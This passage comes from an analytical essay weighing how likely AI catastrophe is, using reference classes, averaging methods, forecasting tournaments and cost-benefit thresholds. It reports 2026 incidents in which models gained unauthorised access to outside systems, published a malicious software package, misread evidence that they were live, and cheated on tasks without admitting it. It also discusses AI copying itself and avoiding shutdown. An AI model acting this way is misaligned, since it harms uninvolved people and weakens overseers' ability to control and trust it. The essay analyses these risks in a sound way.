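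Forecasts about AI don't have this advantage. The economist Robin Hanson had treated advanced AI as the next in a series of jumps in growth, after animal brains, humans, farming and industry, and estimated that the economy might then double every week or two. Another blogger had classed it with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which he said had never come true. Yudkowsky said that if he had to choose a class, its only other members would be the origin of life and the arrival of human designers. That class suggests that people who expect things to go on much as before will look foolish. He called the exchange "reference class tennis". Whatever happens, somebody will be able to say that AI was similar to their examples all along. He preferred to reason about causes, even if that produced only vague predictions.

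Hanson replied in the comments that he had never tried to end the discussion and had spent a lot of time on Yudkowsky's arguments. He said the inside and outside views differ only in degree, because both describe AI using abstractions that leave out detail. He suggested comparing how well different abstractions had worked in the past, including Yudkowsky's own favourites, "intelligence" and "self-improving". This challenge seems fair, because someone who rejects past cases in favour of causal reasoning should still be able to say how often such reasoning has been right about new technologies.

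Freitas-Groff, whose estimates cover both records, finds the charge of reference class tennis "informative but not all that damning". He argues that some classes are more plausible than others, that the spread of estimates suggests a reasonable range, and that people can see which class someone must rely on to get a very high or low figure. His estimates of the chance of extinction over fifty years average about 0.005% when based on known threats such as asteroids and gamma-ray bursts, 3.9% when based on past inventions, and 6.7% when based on more capable species. He concludes that the risk is large enough to deserve attention, but that most of the classes don't support thinking extinction is more likely than not.

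The range is still very wide, with the highest average more than 1,200 times the lowest. It also depends on which classes he included, and a sceptic could lower the bottom to zero by adding failed prophecies of a new world. But the exercise does show that an extreme forecast, such as a 90% chance of extinction, can't come from any of these averages and has to rest on arguments about AI itself.

### Which features caused the outcomes

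A better way to choose is to ask why the past cases turned out as they did and whether AI shares those causes. Most of the many differences between AI and a train or a Stone Age hunter don't matter. Five features of the past cases plausibly affected whether the weaker party stayed in control.

| Feature | Past technologies | Humans arriving among other animals | Today's AI | Highly capable autonomous AI |
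|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Almost none | Pursued their own goals | Carries out long tasks that people set | Would pursue large goals with little supervision |
| Ability to resist correction | None, though owners sometimes resisted | Strong | Limited | Possibly strong |
| Design by the weaker party | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, perhaps with help from other AI |
| Speed | Usually slow enough for people to respond | Often too fast for animals to adapt | Rapid progress, slower adoption | Unknown |
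| Reversible errors | Usually | Not after extinction | Usually | Doubtful if it resists correction |

Agency matters because an agent can try something else when its first attempt fails. A barrier that holds back floods for years may not keep out hunters, who will look for a gap. Some of the sceptics whom Rosenberg and colleagues studied expected AI to remain more like a tool than an agent, with effects resembling those of the internet. If they are right, past technologies are the better reference class. But other sceptics expected AI agents and thought that people or other AI systems would control them adequately, so a sceptic can accept that AI will have agency.

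The ability to resist correction is probably the most important feature, because people managed most earlier dangers by noticing a fault and fixing it. Companies sometimes fought the rules, but CFCs never did anything to stay in use. Today's AI is closer to CFCs than to human hunters in this respect. Melanie Mitchell thought that attentive engineers could at any time have switched off the OpenAI model that reached Hugging Face. Rosenberg and colleagues asked sceptics and worried participants how likely it was that, by the end of 2030, a testing organisation would find AI able to copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down "in the wild". The median sceptic said 1% and the median worried participant 25%.

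Mammoths had no say in what humans were like, whereas humans, the weaker party in this case, design AI. This favours the presumption of manageability for both present and future systems, but how strongly depends on how well designers can choose an AI's goals. One of the sceptics argued that AI trained on human data, with human goals and restrictions, would pick up broadly human values. A worried participant answered that a system can imitate human behaviour in training without sharing the reasons behind it, and may then act differently in a new situation. Engineers don't face this problem when they design a turbojet.

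Speed could favour either side, depending on how fast AI changes compared with how fast people can respond. The sceptics expected robotics, business adoption and a long tail of difficult tasks to slow AI's progress. Whether errors can be undone depends partly on the other features. A company can usually withdraw a faulty model today, but it might not be able to withdraw one that had copied itself elsewhere.

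Today's AI resembles past technologies in most of these features, so it seems reasonable to presume that people can manage it. A highly capable autonomous system would also be designed, as technologies are, but it would resemble the more capable species in its agency and perhaps in its ability to resist correction. For such a system, the presumption from capability gaps between species seems the better starting point unless its designers can show that it accepts correction. Design is the one feature that could change the others, because engineers might be able to build a very capable system that lets people stop it.

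A sceptic can object that this compares real technologies with an imaginary one, and that anyone can make an imaginary machine dangerous by describing it as unstoppable. This is why the features need testing in real systems. By the same reasoning, the good record of today's AI is weak evidence about systems with different features, even if the same company sells them under the same name.

### Two ways to average

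People who can't decide between the classes can give each a weight and combine them. Suppose someone gives 90% weight to a class with a 0.6% risk, Freitas-Groff's lowest estimate from past inventions, and 10% to a class with a 50% risk, roughly the share of large animal species that died out after humans arrived. An ordinary average gives

0.9 × 0.6% + 0.1 × 50% = 5.5%.

Another method averages the log-odds. The odds of an event are its probability p divided by the probability that it won't happen, 1 − p, and log-odds are the logarithm of that ratio. A 0.6% risk has log-odds of about −5.11, and a 50% risk has log-odds of 0, so the combined figure is

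0.9 × (−5.11) + 0.1 × 0 = −4.60,

which converts back to a risk of about 1%.

The answers differ because the ordinary average adds risks while the log-odds average multiplies odds. With a weight of 10%, the 50% class contributes five percentage points to the ordinary average. In the log-odds average, the same weight moves the result a tenth of the way from −5.11 to 0, which multiplies the original odds by about 1.7.

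The ordinary average is correct if the weights are the chances that each class is the right one. In 1,000 situations that look exactly like ours, AI would behave like past inventions in 900, and about five of those would end in catastrophe. In the other 100, it would behave like a more capable species, and 50 would end in catastrophe. The total is about 55 catastrophes, or 5.5%. Someone who accepts the weights and both risks can't consistently believe that the total risk is 1%.

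Averaging log-odds makes more sense when the figures are several people's estimates of the same risk. One person who says 50% because they have no idea can raise an ordinary average a lot but has less influence on an average of log-odds. If everyone learns the same new fact and agrees on how strongly it favours catastrophe, averaging log-odds also gives the same answer whether they revise their estimates before or after you combine them.

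Very low estimates can dominate the log-odds average. If the risk in the first class were 0.006% instead of 0.6%, the ordinary average would fall only from 5.5% to 5.0%, but the log-odds average would fall from 1% to about 0.016%. If one class gave exactly 0%, the log-odds average would be 0% however little weight that class had. Freitas-Groff avoids this by replacing any 0% or 100% with the next most extreme value.

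Ordinary and log-odds averages hardly differ when the estimates are close together. Rosenberg and colleagues averaged log-odds to combine a sceptic's 15% and a worried participant's 31.5% for the question about avoiding shutdown, and got 22.2%. An ordinary average would have given 23.3%. But for the two groups' final medians for existential catastrophe, 0.12% and 20%, an equally weighted ordinary average is about 10%, while an equally weighted log-odds average is 1.7%.

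The ordinary average seems better for choosing between the two records, because the doubt is about which kind of thing AI is. It also shows how much weight each side must give the species record. With these two classes, a total risk below 1% requires a weight of less than about 0.8%, while a total of 20% requires about 39%. No mixture of the two can produce the median sceptic's 0.12%, because the lower class alone gives 0.6%.

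New evidence should change the weights on the two classes as well as the risk within each. Suppose a finding is ten times as likely if catastrophe is coming as it is otherwise. The risk then rises from 0.6% to 5.7% in one class and from 50% to 91% in the other, and someone who kept the old weights would get a total risk of about 14%. But the finding is also more likely if AI belongs in the dangerous class, so the weight on that class should rise from 10% to about 37%. The correct total risk is, by coincidence, also about 37%.

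A single probability doesn't show how much it reflects a lack of evidence. CSET proposes that analysts separately assess the strength of the evidence that a harm will occur and the evidence that it won't. Having little evidence either way is different from having a lot of evidence that the risk is 5.5%.

### How forecasters divided

The Forecasting Research Institute has tried twice to get people with different starting points to agree. In its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and specialists forecast dangers including AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. The institute rewarded them for persuasive arguments as well as accuracy.

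Rosenberg and colleagues report that the median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, against 0.38% for the median superforecaster. For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years, the figures were 12% and 2.13%. The experts also gave higher estimates for other threats, but the difference was much larger for AI, and neither group persuaded the other much.

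Critics suggested that the participants hadn't spent enough time on the arguments, or that the experts didn't know the case for AI risk well enough. The institute's second study, with eleven sceptics and eleven worried participants, partly tested these objections. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the median worried participant 31. None of the worried participants raised their estimates, while some sceptics raised theirs and others lowered theirs. By the end, the highest estimate among the sceptics was 2% and the lowest among the worried participants was 2.4%, though the groups' medians were far apart.

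Base rates influenced participants' initial views much more than whether they changed their minds. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while the worried group began with what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived. Only one of the 22 participants gave a base rate as the reason for a new estimate. That participant lowered their estimate from 22.9% to 17.5% after finding evidence that *Homo sapiens* had been less deadly to other human species than the participant had thought.

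In one recorded call, a worried participant tried to find out which reference class a sceptic was using. He asked whether the sceptic would still base his forecast on humanity's long survival if a far more intelligent alien species arrived on Earth, wanting different things and perhaps finding oxygen poisonous. If not, he said, they should be discussing whether AI was like the aliens. The sceptic thought it possible that very capable AI would turn out fine, or that dangerous AI would arrive after 2100. He thought the world was too complicated for events to follow the feared story, and that extinction within one human lifetime was a very narrow prediction. The worried participant asked why complexity would make people safer, since most of the unforeseen possibilities might also be bad.

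The groups may have been choosing different reference classes for different periods. The median worried participant expected AI to have as much power relative to humans as humans have relative to other species in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. Three of the eleven sceptics said it would never happen. A sceptic who expects AI to remain a manageable technology for another four centuries can accept the comparison with species and still think it has little bearing on the risk before 2100.

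The participants also looked for events before 2030 that might narrow their disagreement. The best they found was the question of whether AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown, but they expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical worried participant. Most of that would come from worried participants lowering their estimates slightly if testers found no such abilities. Other news would affect only one side. If several well-known AI safety researchers halved their own estimates of the risk, the median worried participant's estimate would fall from 25% to 6%, while the median sceptic's wouldn't change.

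By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions from the 2022 tournament had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both the superforecasters and the specialists had underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters more badly. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the outcomes that occurred, against 24.6% for specialists. One of those outcomes was an AI achieving a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, to which superforecasters had given 2.3% and specialists 8.6%.

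This counts against the sceptics' assumption of slow change, at least in what AI can do, but it isn't evidence that people will lose control of AI. It matters mainly for timing, because if capabilities keep arriving earlier than sceptics expect, the comparison with more capable species may become relevant well before 2450.

Across all 38 questions, however, the superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate. The specialists were further off on some, such as the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity. Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. This gives sceptics only limited support for expecting the future to resemble the past, because the Forecasting Research Institute notes that many of the questions were about slow-moving trends or unlikely events that didn't happen.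 A rule that assumes no change will do well on those questions but miss every event that has never happened before.

The institute had hoped accuracy on these questions would show whose long-term forecasts to trust. It found almost no correlation between people's accuracy and how much existential risk they expected, so the results so far give little reason to prefer either side's estimate for 2100.

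## Deciding what would overturn the presumption

Forecasters' track records haven't shown whose estimate of AI risk to trust, but companies and governments still have to decide what to do. If they adopt the sceptic's presumption, the hard part is deciding how much evidence would overturn it. A sceptic who never specifies an amount can dismiss every new finding as insufficient, and a worried person can do the same with good news.

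### Higher stakes, lower bar

Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, argues that the standard of evidence should depend on how bad a mistake would be. The worse a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. He takes two examples from the philosopher Heather Douglas. Emergency room doctors act on weak evidence because they would rather test many healthy people than send home one person who is having a heart attack. Criminal courts, which would rather free some guilty people than imprison an innocent one, demand strong evidence.

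Price's main case is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the seals in the booster rockets, had warned six months earlier that the seals might fail. The day before the launch, with freezing weather forecast, they argued for hours that it was too dangerous to fly. NASA officials objected, and Thiokol's managers overruled their own engineers. NASA's management said it aimed for a risk of 1 in 100,000 launches, while the NASA engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman put the risk at about 1 in 100. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, so the engineers' estimate was much closer.

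For AI, Price wants a far stricter standard than NASA's. He suggests commercial aviation, which has roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk. The median sceptic's estimate of 0.12% is about 12,000 times higher. But it isn't clear what the equivalent of one flight would be for AI, and nobody could prove that even the risk of natural extinction meets such a standard. The lowest upper limit that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues put on that risk was about 1 in 870,000 a year.

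The *Challenger* engineers also had a better case than most people who warn about AI. They had designed the system and could name the part that would fail and the weather that would cause the failure. Price accepts that their expertise was unusually clear-cut. He still puts the heavier burden of proof on anyone who dismisses the risk from AI, because we could lose everything if they are wrong.

That is a convincing reason to take the risk seriously, which requires little sacrifice. It's less helpful for deciding whether to spend a trillion dollars or stop a technology, because either would be a serious mistake if the danger were imaginary. CERN accepted a similar burden of proof for the Large Hadron Collider, but it could meet that burden with calculations and astronomical observations, without giving up the machine.

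### When a precaution is worth its cost

A precaution is worth taking if it prevents more expected harm than it costs. Suppose p is the chance of a catastrophe, L is the loss it would cause, and e is the share of the risk that the precaution would remove. The expected loss it prevents is p × e × L, so a precaution that costs C is worth taking if

p > C / (eL).

Suppose a set of safety measures costs 1% of one year's world output, which is more than a trillion dollars. The measures would remove 10% of the risk of a catastrophe that would cost 50 years of output. They are then worth their cost if the probability of catastrophe exceeds a threshold of 0.01 / (0.1 × 50), or 0.2%.

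The median sceptic's 0.12% is slightly too low to justify these measures, while the worried group's 20% is a hundred times higher than necessary. But a sceptic who allows for being badly mistaken might raise 0.12% to about 0.6%, as in the earlier calculation using Ord and colleagues' formula, and should then pay for the measures too.

The threshold depends on numbers that people can dispute. If the measures removed only 1% of the risk, the threshold would rise to 2%. Fifty years of output understates the loss from extinction, since it leaves out eight billion lives and everyone who might have lived later. Multiplying the loss by ten lowers the threshold to 0.02%. However, anyone who keeps raising the estimated loss can justify any precaution against any danger, however far-fetched.

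Philosophers call this problem "Pascal's mugging", after an imaginary mugger who gets your wallet by threatening an absurdly large harm. Price replies that the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are far from tiny. That doesn't settle much, because sceptics dispute those probabilities, and a mugger can claim 10% as easily as one in a billion. His other suggestion, to rely on the expertise of those raising the concern, is more useful, though the experts disagree about AI.

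A precaution can also make things worse, and then e is negative and no level of risk would justify it. A pause that only careful companies observed might do this by letting careless ones take the lead. C should include whatever people lose by waiting, such as medicines that AI would have helped to discover. Andreessen would put C much higher than 1% of a year's output.

People can therefore accept the presumption of manageability for some decisions and not for others. Someone could reasonably set it aside when deciding whether to require cheap safety audits, but act on it when deciding whether to ban a technology.

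### Unreliable numbers and needless alarms

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of extinction risk from AI aren't reliable enough to guide policy. A forecaster can base a probability on similar past cases or on a well-tested theory, and they think AI extinction has neither, so the published figures are guesses that look like measurements. Price answers this sort of objection by saying that risk managers nearly always have to work with imprecise and disputed probabilities. Doing nothing is also an option that needs justification.

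Both sides have a point, because how precise the probability needs to be depends on what the measures cost. If the measures in the example cost a hundredth as much, the threshold would be 0.002%, and they would be worth taking whether the true risk was 0.12% or 20%. If they cost ten times as much, the threshold would be 2%, which lies between the two groups' estimates, and the unreliability of those estimates would be a serious problem. The objection is strongest against expensive measures. It applies to low estimates too, since someone who trusts none of the numbers can't use 0.12% to show that a precaution isn't worth its cost.

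Sceptics also worry that the cost of false alarms adds up. A society that spent 1% of a year's output on each of fifty alarms would spend half a year's output in total. With the other numbers unchanged, it would break even if each danger had a 0.2% chance of coming true. If the true chance were a tenth of that, it would spend ten times what it got back. The record of false alarms seems to belong in the estimate of p. If people who give a certain kind of warning usually exaggerate, that is a reason to lower p before comparing it with the threshold.

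Precautions can also hurt people, as the needless American swine flu vaccination campaign did. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a strain of flu resembling the one that killed 40–50 million people in 1918–19. President Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country. Hansen and Tickner report that about 40 million of 200 million Americans were vaccinated before officials suspended the campaign. By mid-December, officials had received reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare neurological disease, six of them fatal. The syndrome affected one in 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people, compared with fewer than one in a million unvaccinated people.

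The formula suggests that the original decision was better than it looks. The 1968 flu pandemic had cost the United States about $3.9 billion. If vaccination could have prevented half of a similar loss, $135 million was worth spending as long as the chance of a pandemic was above about 7%. More than 4,100 lawsuits helped push the total cost to roughly $225 million, which raises the threshold to about 12%, without counting the deaths. Since no new strain had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic, the experts could reasonably have thought the chance was higher.

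They may still have missed a better option. One member of the government's vaccine committee suggested making and storing the vaccine until the signs of a pandemic were clearer. According to the minutes, the committee never really discussed this. By some accounts, a few members talked it over during a break and decided that distributing the vaccine would take too long. Meanwhile, British researchers gave the virus to six volunteers, saw only minor symptoms in four of them, and concluded that mass vaccination was unnecessary.

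For AI, the equivalent of a stockpile would be working out how to stop or withdraw a dangerous system, and who could give the order, before anybody knows whether that will be necessary. Most of this preparation would lose us little if the alarm turned out to be false. But like the stored vaccine, it wouldn't help if the danger grew faster than people could respond.

### Whether people have cried wolf about AI

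In late 2024 the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose said that AI safety advocates had a "crying wolf problem", because companies keep releasing new systems and the world has not ended. If he is right, the record of warnings about AI may be a better reason for scepticism than failed predictions about earlier technologies such as trains.

Hastings-Woodhouse devoted the second half of her essay to looking for these false alarms. She asked on Twitter for any specific prediction of an AI catastrophe that had already failed, and received none that met her standard. The search wasn't thorough, since fewer than 10,000 people saw the post and her followers tend to agree with her. But her distinction between predicting a disaster and asking for caution is useful, and several of the usual examples of false alarms are requests for caution.

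| Warning | Type | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI holds back the full GPT-2, 2019 | Caution about misuse | OpenAI released it after nine months |
| Open letter asking for a six-month pause, 2023 | Call for caution | No leading laboratory paused |
| The Future Society's computing threshold, 2023 | Call for caution | Models were already above it |
| Hinton expects AI smarter than people in 5 to 20 years, 2023 | Prediction with dates | Open until 2043 |
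| Coxon says AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, 2026 | Possibility with a date | Open |

OpenAI worried that people would use GPT-2, an early language model, to write fake news and spam, so it released the larger versions in stages. At the end, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The company was probably too cautious about that model, but it hadn't predicted the end of the world, and the delay did little harm.

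The computing threshold is a better example for the sceptics. The Future Society, a nonprofit, proposed strict rules for models trained with between 10²³ and 10²⁶ arithmetical operations, arguing that such models might pose an existential risk if they were seriously misaligned. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks the lower figure was a mistake, because Meta had already released Llama 2-70B, a model above that threshold that anyone could download. A call for caution can therefore be wrong without being a failed prediction, if the restrictions it proposes are too burdensome for the risk they address.

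The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus shows that people can want caution without expecting doom. According to CGTN's *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'* (2023), he signed the letter asking for a pause but did not sign a later statement that called for reducing the risk of extinction from AI.

Sceptics have a fair reply. Anyone who asks for an expensive precaution must think the risk is above some threshold, and a series of harmless outcomes can count against repeated claims of that kind. Suppose someone had given each of twenty successive models a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, and all twenty turned out to be harmless. By that person's estimate, there was only a 36% chance of this happening, so they should now be somewhat less confident. This test is hard to apply because people rarely give a number for a particular model.

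Hastings-Woodhouse thinks it will be fair to say that the AI safety community cried wolf if no AI capable of disempowering humanity has appeared within ten years of her essay, or by about 2035.

Coxon's warning is harder to score, because he could still be right even if people survive the decade. Survival would also be weak evidence against Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within ten years. Humanity's survival to 2036 would favour an estimate of 0.1% over one of 10% by only about 1.1 to 1.

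In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) defends Coxon against attacks on his character and thinks Coxon, who has worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, is well placed to describe what people there believe. But Marcus doubts that those people know much about the world outside their technical field. He says nobody who predicts extinction has given a sophisticated account of how a hostile superintelligence would kill every human. He also argues that a decade of talk of extinction has made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful.

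Marcus's main objection is strong against confident claims of extinction. It is weaker against a permanent loss of control, which wouldn't require killing anybody. It also doesn't address the most useful part of Hubinger's post, which Marcus quotes. Hubinger wrote that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (making its goals fit human ones) and isn't clearly on track to get one. Outsiders can ask the company for its plan, though they can't check Hubinger's 10% figure.

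### The incidents of 2026

The behaviour of real systems should count for more than anyone's warnings. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

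The case that worried Anthropic most involved Claude Mythos 5. Forkast reports that the model found a document mentioning a software package that didn't exist, wrote a malicious version, and opened an account on a public software repository to publish it. Fifteen real systems, including a security company's scanner, downloaded and ran the package. Across the four cases, Anthropic repeatedly found "biased reasoning", in which Claude disregarded or misread evidence that it was on the real internet, and "recklessness", a willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task.

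Such behaviour looks very rare or quite common, depending on which tests one counts. TechSpot's *Anthropic admits Claude isn't "perfectly aligned" after AI models went rogue* (2026) says that Anthropic's first review found three incidents across six of 141,006 test runs, about 1 in 23,500. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing as serious beyond the four cases. But in a separate test, the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, about one in five.

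Neither figure measures the risk in ordinary use. The first is probably low partly because the model could not reach a real system in most of those runs. The second comes from one model attempting one hacking challenge. In both sets of tests, the testers had switched off safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released models.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the four incidents in Anthropic's September assessment to both poor operational security and the models' faults. A sceptic can emphasise the first cause, since people made the setup mistakes and can fix them. Encouragingly, in one of the first three incidents, the newest of the three models worked out for itself that its target was real and stopped.

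The timing is more troubling for the presumption that AI is manageable. One of the four incidents happened in January, and Anthropic didn't find it until August, when staff were gathering transcripts for METR, an outside group that evaluates AI. People can only learn from small failures if they notice them, and seven months is a long time in AI development. On the other hand, preparing for outside scrutiny led to the discovery.

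These incidents show that capable models sometimes behave recklessly and can harm people who have nothing to do with a test, but not that humanity is losing control of AI. The models were carrying out tasks that people had given them. A broader loss of control would mean that people tried to stop such systems and couldn't.

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, measures a milder fault across more models. One of its tests measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free storage space. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

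OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Astra and Fable are among the most capable models available, so more capable models don't inevitably cheat more. People worried about AI should count this as evidence that the problem is manageable. Still, an agent that cheats in 0.8% of runs would cheat about 8,000 times in a million similar tasks. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers can't train models on them, but a model might still recognise that it is being tested.

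Gray Swan classifies this test under "loss of control", although deleting someone's file is far less serious than taking over the world. The connection depends on whether small faults predict large ones. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) mentions an Anthropic study from August in which models that learned to cheat during training later developed more serious kinds of misbehaviour. That supports the worry that small faults predict large ones, but it also means developers can look for cheating and correct it early.

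Whether models admit to cheating may matter even more than how much they cheat. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked.

### Evidence that should move each side

How much evidence each side needs depends on the decision. The table uses the same invented loss and 10% reduction in risk as before. It shows how strongly new evidence would have to favour one outcome over the other before the median sceptic, at 0.12%, should accept a precaution, or the median worried participant, at 20%, should reject it.

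| Cost, as a share of a year's output | Threshold | For the sceptic to accept | For the worried participant to reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2% | 1.7 to 1 for catastrophe | 125 to 1 against |
| 10% | 2% | 17 to 1 for catastrophe | 12 to 1 against |
| 50% | 10% | 92 to 1 for catastrophe | 2.25 to 1 against |

To think catastrophe as likely as not, the sceptic would need evidence about 800 times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't. Much weaker evidence would be enough to support the cheapest of these precautions. If the incidents of 2026 were twice as likely in a world heading for catastrophe, they would raise the sceptic's estimate from 0.12% to about 0.24%, which is enough to support that precaution. A sceptic who thinks that early versions of any complicated technology misbehave like this may say that the incidents were equally likely either way, and leave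 the estimate at 0.12%.

Some possible findings would be much harder to explain away. A sceptic should become more worried if:

- a model outside a test copies itself or keeps running while its operators are trying to stop it
- developers train a fault out of a model, but it comes back whenever the model can tell that nobody is testing it
- reckless behaviour becomes more common, or takes longer to detect, as models become more capable
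- a company discovers a dangerous fault but keeps the system running because its customers depend on it.

A worried person should become less worried if:

- cheating and recklessness keep falling in more capable models, in ordinary use as well as in tests
- researchers secretly train bad goals into models, and independent auditors reliably find them
- agents with wide access to money and computers work for years and accept correction, even when it stops them from finishing a task
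- developers find and fix serious incidents within days, before the next model is ready.

Good news will persuade worried people only if companies can't pick which results to publish. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that section for METR. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could veto or redact their review. It redacted nothing, and they didn't change their conclusions. A worried person could still reasonably give such a review less weight than one by investigators with full access and the right to publish.

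Other kinds of news should change people's views much less than they usually do. Another year without a catastrophe is weak evidence about systems that nobody has built yet. An alarming estimate from someone inside an AI company is also weak evidence unless it comes with something outsiders can check, such as a test result or the absence of a plan.
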